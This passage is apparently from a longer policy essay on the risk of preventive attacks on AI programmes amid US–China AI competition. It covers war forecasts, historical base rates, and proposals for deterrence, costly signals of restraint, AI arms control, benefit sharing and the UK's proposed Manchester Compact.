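Metaculus' *Will there be nuclear conflict* put the chance of nuclear conflict between any of the United States, China and Taiwan at 2% before 2030 and 4% before 2035. The 4% is a third of the 12% forecast for a US–China war, which implies that about one such war in three would become nuclear. This comparison is rough, because the nuclear forecast is older and might also count a Chinese nuclear attack on Taiwan alone.

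Experts surveyed in November and December 2025 by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, sound much gloomier. The council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) reported that 40% of them expected another world war within ten years. IFLScience gives the exact share as 41.2% and notes that nearly half of the respondents were American. The survey had about 450 respondents from 72 countries, according to Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026).

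The 41% figure is the share of experts who answered yes, which is different from a 41% chance of war. If experts answered yes whenever they thought a world war more likely than not, their average estimate could be anywhere from about 21% to 71%. Even the bottom of that range is well above the Metaculus figure, but a world war could also begin in Europe or the Middle East. Of the experts who expected a world war, 43% (about 18% of all respondents) thought it would start around Taiwan.

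The same experts were much more worried about Taiwan. TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036* reports that the share expecting China to try to take the island by force rose from 50% to 65% and then 70% in successive surveys. Most of them therefore seem to expect that the United States would stay out or that the fighting would not grow into a world war.

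The Council on Foreign Relations asked experts about a shorter period and a less serious event: a crisis between China and Taiwan during 2026, which could end without fighting. They put the chance at 50% or more. But they gave 28 of the survey's 30 scenarios at least an even chance of happening within the year, so they may have assigned high probabilities somewhat too readily.

All the figures that have a date come from late 2025. They predate Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf and the faster AI progress of 2026, so forecasters might well give different answers now.

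### What past wars suggest

The historical rate of great-power war depends heavily on which period one uses. By one reasonable count, great powers fought each other nine times between 1815 and 1953, or about once every 15 years: the Crimean War, the European wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, the Russo-Japanese War, the two world wars, the Soviet–Japanese battles of 1939, and the Korean War. If that rate still applied, the chance of at least one such war in the eight years from 2027 to 2034 would be about 41%.

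There has been no comparable war since the Korean armistice, although Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of an event after a long run without one. It starts by treating every possible annual probability as equally likely. After *n* years without a war, it puts the chance of at least one in the next *m* years at

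*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 73 years without a great-power war, the estimated chance of one in the next eight years is about 10%. The United States and China have fought one war in the 77 years since the People's Republic was founded, and at that rate the chance of another in the next eight years is also about 10%.

The Metaculus forecast is therefore close to what the period since 1953 would suggest. That period is probably the better guide as long as nuclear deterrence holds. If AI seriously weakened deterrence, the older and much higher rate would become more relevant.

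### How much of the risk comes from AI

None of these forecasts isolates a war caused by AI or a preventive attack on AI facilities. The 12% covers a US–China war for any reason, so the chance of one that begins with a preventive attack on an AI programme should be lower. That chance before 2035 would be 1.2% if one in ten of these wars began that way and 4% if one in three did, though nobody has good evidence for either share.

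The overall forecast also doesn't show how much AI might change the risk. Suppose forecasters think there is a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives before 2035, and an 8% chance of war if it doesn't. An overall forecast of 12% then implies a 21% chance of war if it does arrive. But the overall forecast would also be 12% if they thought the chance of war was 12% with or without transformative AI. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years therefore can't simply adopt the Metaculus figure.

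Delaney's 42% estimate for a Chinese effort to delay American AI is more relevant, but it includes covert sabotage. The RAND researchers who consider preventive war unlikely do not estimate its probability.

Forecasters could estimate the risk better by answering separate questions about covert sabotage, an open attack on a data centre in peacetime, and a war that follows such an attack. They could also estimate each probability twice, once assuming that a country is visibly close to AGI and once assuming that none is. The difference between the two estimates would show how much danger they think the race adds.

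## Reducing the incentive to attack

A government has little reason to attack a rival's AI programme if it expects the attack to fail, expects the consequences to be too severe, or does not fear the rival's success. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways to prevent such attacks into three corresponding approaches: protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward.

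### Protecting AI programmes

A country can reduce a rival's incentive to attack by making its own AI progress harder to stop by force. It can intercept attacks, hide or strengthen its facilities, or spread the work across enough sites that losing several would matter little. It pays for most of this in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. Duplicate equipment and tight security also make companies less efficient, and Mueller notes that the US government has limited influence over firms that see no need for them. An attacker can look for the weakest point, so expensive defences may achieve little if they leave one important gap.

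Defences deter an attack much more easily when the attacker expects to lose a lot by launching it. In the earlier worked example, launching an open attack carried an expected loss of 21 and would avoid a loss of 50 if it succeeded, so it was worthwhile only if its chance of success was above 42%. Defences that cut that chance from 60% to 40% would deter it. Launching the covert attack carried an expected loss of only 0.6, so defences would have to cut its chance of success from 20% to about 1% to deter it.

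The "preempt" part of this approach means destroying the weapons or hacking units that a rival might use. This would often itself be a preventive attack, and it could start the war it was meant to avoid.

Frelinger and Mueller propose a national strategy of protection, which they call AGI Rideout. In Cold War planning, to "ride out" an attack meant to absorb it before retaliating, instead of launching missiles on warning. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so it could avoid disaster however AI developed. They think an all-out race to AGI is dangerous for the United States, and their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it.

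A resilient American industry gives China less to gain by attacking, while good countermeasures make falling behind less frightening for the United States and so give it less reason to attack China. But a country might need years to build defences against weapons that a rival's AI designed in weeks.

Mazarr makes resilience the centre of a similar strategy, Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would also promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Mazarr expects AI's dangers to build up gradually, through terrorism, cyberattacks and accidents. Better cybersecurity and disaster recovery would help with all of these. RAND adds that resilience could become a source of national advantage if damaging AI incidents become common. Much of the spending on resilience would therefore be worthwhile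 even if no government planned an attack. But a country investing to keep up is hard to distinguish from one trying to get ahead, so this part of the plan could keep the race going.

### Threatening retaliation

Threats are meant to convince a potential attacker that it could not bear the consequences of attacking. They add little to American military spending, because the United States already maintains forces to deter China, but making them believable is harder.

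Nuclear weapons discourage large attacks because even a small chance of nuclear war is frightening, but few people would believe a threat to use them over minor sabotage. Threatening to destroy the attacker's data centres in return might not deter sabotage either. China would lose a larger share of its computing power in such an exchange, but Mueller points out that a state that is losing the race might accept the trade.

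A government could make its smaller threats more credible by staking its reputation on them. It could also put data centres near cities, so that an attack would be more likely to escalate. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping them away from cities, because its supporters want sabotage to stay limited. Precise red lines also make threats more credible, but they show an opponent how far it can safely go.

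Retaliation also depends on knowing who attacked. In the earlier example, the covert attack gave the attacker a net gain of 9.4. To deter it, a victim with a 20% chance of identifying the attacker would have to threaten a punishment of 47, almost half the harm of a major war. With an 80% chance, a punishment of 12 would be enough.

Threats can backfire because forces that can retaliate can usually also strike first, so a frightened rival may see preparations for retaliation as preparations for war.

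### Reassuring a rival

A state may attack preventively if it believes that a shift in power would threaten its vital interests and that no promise could remove the threat. Reassurance aims to change those beliefs. Threats alone may fail to deter leaders who think peace would be worse than a very risky war, as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

Possible measures include joint AI research, technology exchange and more openness about American plans. Mueller suggests that even a group of countries without China might reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed able to moderate American behaviour. But sharing technology strengthens a rival that may attack anyway. Reputations also change slowly, and foreign governments will give more weight to an all-out effort to win the race than to friendly speeches. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour.

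He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. This would take almost no resources, but AI companies have more influence than the government over what people expect from AGI, and they have strong reasons to make dramatic claims to investors.

### How the United States could signal restraint

Patell and Guest examine reassurance in the most detail. They define restraint as a US decision not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it acquires AI that would make doing so easy. They use "trampling" to mean using AI to destroy another country's independence.

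Patell and Guest argue that a government promise can matter even though private companies develop American AI, because the government could buy or take over the most dangerous capabilities, and other countries may assume it already controls them. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as evidence of American state power.

A promise alone is weak evidence, because an aggressive government would make the same promise. Patell and Guest therefore consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the United States bears the burden and whether its later behaviour affects that burden. They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which remove the option of trampling.

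| Mechanism | What the United States gives up | AI example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Something later, but only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty | Dominance may be worth more than a good reputation |
| Sunk costs | Something now, whatever it does later | A large research project to make AI models respect sovereignty | An aggressive government would pay too |
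| Installment costs | Something in future, whatever it does | Permanent funding for that research | The payments do not make dominance less attractive |
| Reducible costs | Something now, which it recovers by keeping its promise | AI chips in a country that could seize them | The stake may be too small |
| Foreclosure guarantee | The ability to trample | Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | Rivals cannot easily rule out secret weapons |

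The pledge would be more credible if developers also wrote it into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The government could require a public process for changing these rules and audit any model that lacked them. An official who wanted to misuse the models would then face delays and publicity, but could probably still overcome them.

Chips are a promising stake because their owner can use them remotely. The United States could run its models on chips in a country over which it had little control, and that country could destroy the chips if the United States abused its power against anyone. Money is less suitable because the United States would eventually want it back, and could attack once the money was returned.

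In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler described weapons that cannot strike first, which he called "active shields". Such a weapon would have to recognise an enemy attack, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A missile that disables itself in a rival's airspace is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest also suggest a switch that automatically cuts power to important military data centres if it detects an American first strike. This would constrain the government more firmly than a pledge, but a false alarm could cripple the country's defences.

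Guarantees about AI models are even harder to provide. Developers cannot yet make models reliably refuse particular requests. Even if they could, a rival would need proof that the United States had no secret models and that its safe models would not help build unsafe successors. A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

### Why future power and changing leaders weaken these signals

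Rivals need to know how the United States would behave with far more power than it has now. Its current behaviour is weak evidence of this, and a penalty that matters today might not matter then. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a restrained government becomes aggressive. Voters may choose new leaders, or the same leaders may change their minds as dominance comes within reach.

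The formal model in Patell and Guest's appendix shows how much these problems matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a preventive war has a payoff of -20 for each side, and that being trampled has a payoff of -80 for the rival. Trampling the rival has a payoff of 100 for an aggressive American government and 0 for a restrained one. Peace without trampling has a payoff of 0 for everyone.

A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would accept up to 120, because peace would save it 20 and let it gain 100 later. An aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it. Installment costs are uninformative for the same reason.

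A government can tie its hands by accepting a penalty for breaking a promise not to dominate its rival. This can work if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominance. If dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government, a loss of reputation worth 10 would still leave it 90 better off after breaking the promise, while a penalty of 100 would restrain it. But if AI raised the value of dominance to 500, a penalty of 100 would no longer be enough. Placing chips in a foreign country as a guarantee has the same weakness, because today's chips might be worth little to a country with much more powerful AI.

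To include changing intentions, let *p* be the chance that a restrained government has become aggressive by the time it can trample its rival. The rival loses 20 by fighting now and expects to lose 80 × *p* by waiting. It therefore holds back only if

*p* ≤ 20/80 = 25%

A rival could easily doubt that the chance was so low, since it might have to trust several future American presidents.

Although the appendix assumes that a newly aggressive government would break the promise, a penalty large enough to restrain any aggressive government would restrain that one too. Changing intentions therefore matter most if later leaders might want dominance more than anyone expected when the country made the promise.

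### When restraint could succeed

Patell and Guest are cautious about the hardest case, in which adversaries are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to trample them. Restraint would then require great political effort and probably technical breakthroughs.

The outlook is more hopeful if adversaries have realistic doubts that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. In the example, suppose the rival thinks there is only a 50% chance of this. Its expected loss from an aggressive US government falls from 80 to 40, so it can tolerate a 50% chance that the US government becomes aggressive. If it puts the chance of a decisive advantage below 25%, it should not attack even if it is sure that American leaders are hostile. Several modest signals might therefore be enough to keep a worried rival from attacking, and they might need to last only until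 it caught up.

Some of the modest measures are ordinary reforms. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, and could demand fuller reports on secret weapons programmes. The consultation requirement would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. A rapid attack by autonomous weapons might meet neither condition. New rules for secret AI weapons could also backfire by suggesting that the United States was about to have some.

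Restraint is probably most useful against a government that is still undecided about attacking. It would do much less to reassure leaders already convinced that the United States meant to destroy them, and those are the leaders most likely to attack. Its strongest forms are also politically unlikely, as Patell and Guest acknowledge. An American president who wants to win the AI race probably won't put the country's best chips where a foreign government could seize them.

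### Why AI is hard to control by treaty

Agreed limits on AI could go further and reduce the shift in power itself. But Vaynman and Volpe (in Kreps and colleagues) argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. To tell civilian from military AI, inspectors would need access to code, training data and internal systems, and that access would also expose trade secrets and military weaknesses.

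This is why they reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. A nuclear inspector at a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but someone who examined its main AI models might learn the workings of many of its weapons. AI could also make arms control harder for other weapons. For example, an uncrewed cargo ship could carry missiles and look like any other cargo ship.

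Vaynman and Volpe propose making military uses of AI easier to recognise while letting countries keep developing the technology. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and require military systems to have digital watermarks, separate hardware or isolated networks. There is a precedent in rocketry. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos and leaving space rockets above ground. They did this mainly to protect the missiles, but it also made the two easier to tell apart.

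Companies might join the cartel to keep access to government customers. American chemical firms took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

The cartel would do more to control AI weapons than to stop preventive attacks. Its rules would identify military systems, but a rival may be most afraid of a general-purpose model in a commercial laboratory. Vaynman and Volpe also accept that the cartel could work only if secret cheating brought no more than a small, brief advantage and the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. Under those conditions, governments would have much less reason to attack even without a cartel.

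Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls for a rapid move to détente based on AI arms control, but sees little sign of an agreement between the United States and China. The Cold War parallel he draws is only partly encouraging, because the superpowers negotiated their main limits on nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. If an AI agreement also has to wait for a serious scare, that scare might lead to an attack before the two sides can reach an agreement.

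### Sharing the benefits

*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* makes a more optimistic case for cooperation. If AI produces enormous wealth, states may prefer a secure share of it to a gamble on dominance. The essay recommends that governments prepare plans for shared benefits and verified defences. In its view, they are unlikely to change course now, but they could adopt such plans quickly once the dangers of racing became obvious. AI might help them design the inspections and negotiate the terms.

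Sharing wealth does not necessarily make a rival feel safe. Suppose two countries each have an income of 50, and AI raises their combined income from 100 to 1,000. If one country gets a tenth of the new total, its income doubles to 100. But the other country's income rises to 900, so it can spend nine times as much on weapons. A government that cares mainly about prosperity should welcome this deal, while one that fears for its survival may not.

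Benefit sharing also faces the commitment problem, because the leader could stop paying once it was strong enough. A rival would be safer with chips on its own territory than with a promise of annual payments. But those chips would also help it catch up, which American export controls are meant to prevent.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international AI agreement called the Manchester Compact. In 2027 Britain will lead the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. Burnham hopes its leaders will approve the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

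10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these directly concerns preventive attack, and the proposal contains no promise to leave other countries' AI programmes alone. It could still help, because independent checks and prompt reports would give governments better evidence about foreign laboratories. Burnham is particularly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, the development most likely to alarm a rival. If every leading country kept humans in charge of AI research, progress might be slower and easier to follow.

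International guardrails face large obstacles. President Trump has dismissed the need for them, writing in September that AI needs only a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The timetable is also slow. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait for the 2027 summit (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*), and Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

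The G20's record suggests that a vague agreement is much more likely than a binding one. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, describes an analysis of 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 that found the group never discussed AI governance in terms of competition or rivalry. G20 members can evidently keep talking about AI through wars and trade disputes. But the AI principles they adopted in 2019 were not binding, and the race between the United States and China intensified anyway.

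### Measures that undermine each other

A government cannot simply adopt all these measures at once. Moving data centres underground makes them harder to attack, but a rival may conclude that the government is preparing to seek dominance without interference. MAIM would forbid such bunkers. Backup copies and spare computing capacity are less provocative, because ordinary companies keep them too.

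Secrecy causes a similar conflict. Mazarr wants the United States both to be open about its posture and to hide parts of its AI system. These aims are partly compatible, since inspectors could test what American models can do without learning where the backup copies are. But a country that hides whole data centres cannot convincingly promise that it has no secret project.

Openness can also provoke an attack by revealing how far ahead a country is. Suppose a rival would attack if it thought there was more than a 40% chance that the leader was close to a decisive advantage. If it put the chance at 25%, it would not attack without inspections, but inspections that revealed the truth would have a 25% chance of confirming its fears and leading it to attack. If it put the chance at 60%, it would attack without inspections, and inspections would give it a 40% chance of learning that it had no need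 to. Openness therefore helps most when suspicion is already high. Because inspections may only confirm a rival's fears when a country really is far ahead, such a country should combine openness with credible restraint.

Some measures avoid most of these conflicts. Mueller recommends talks between the United States and China about shared AI risks, which don't expose targets or threaten anyone. He also sees no drawback to getting better at tracing cyberattacks and sabotage. This would make covert attacks riskier and governments less likely to retaliate against the wrong country or mistake an accident for an attack.
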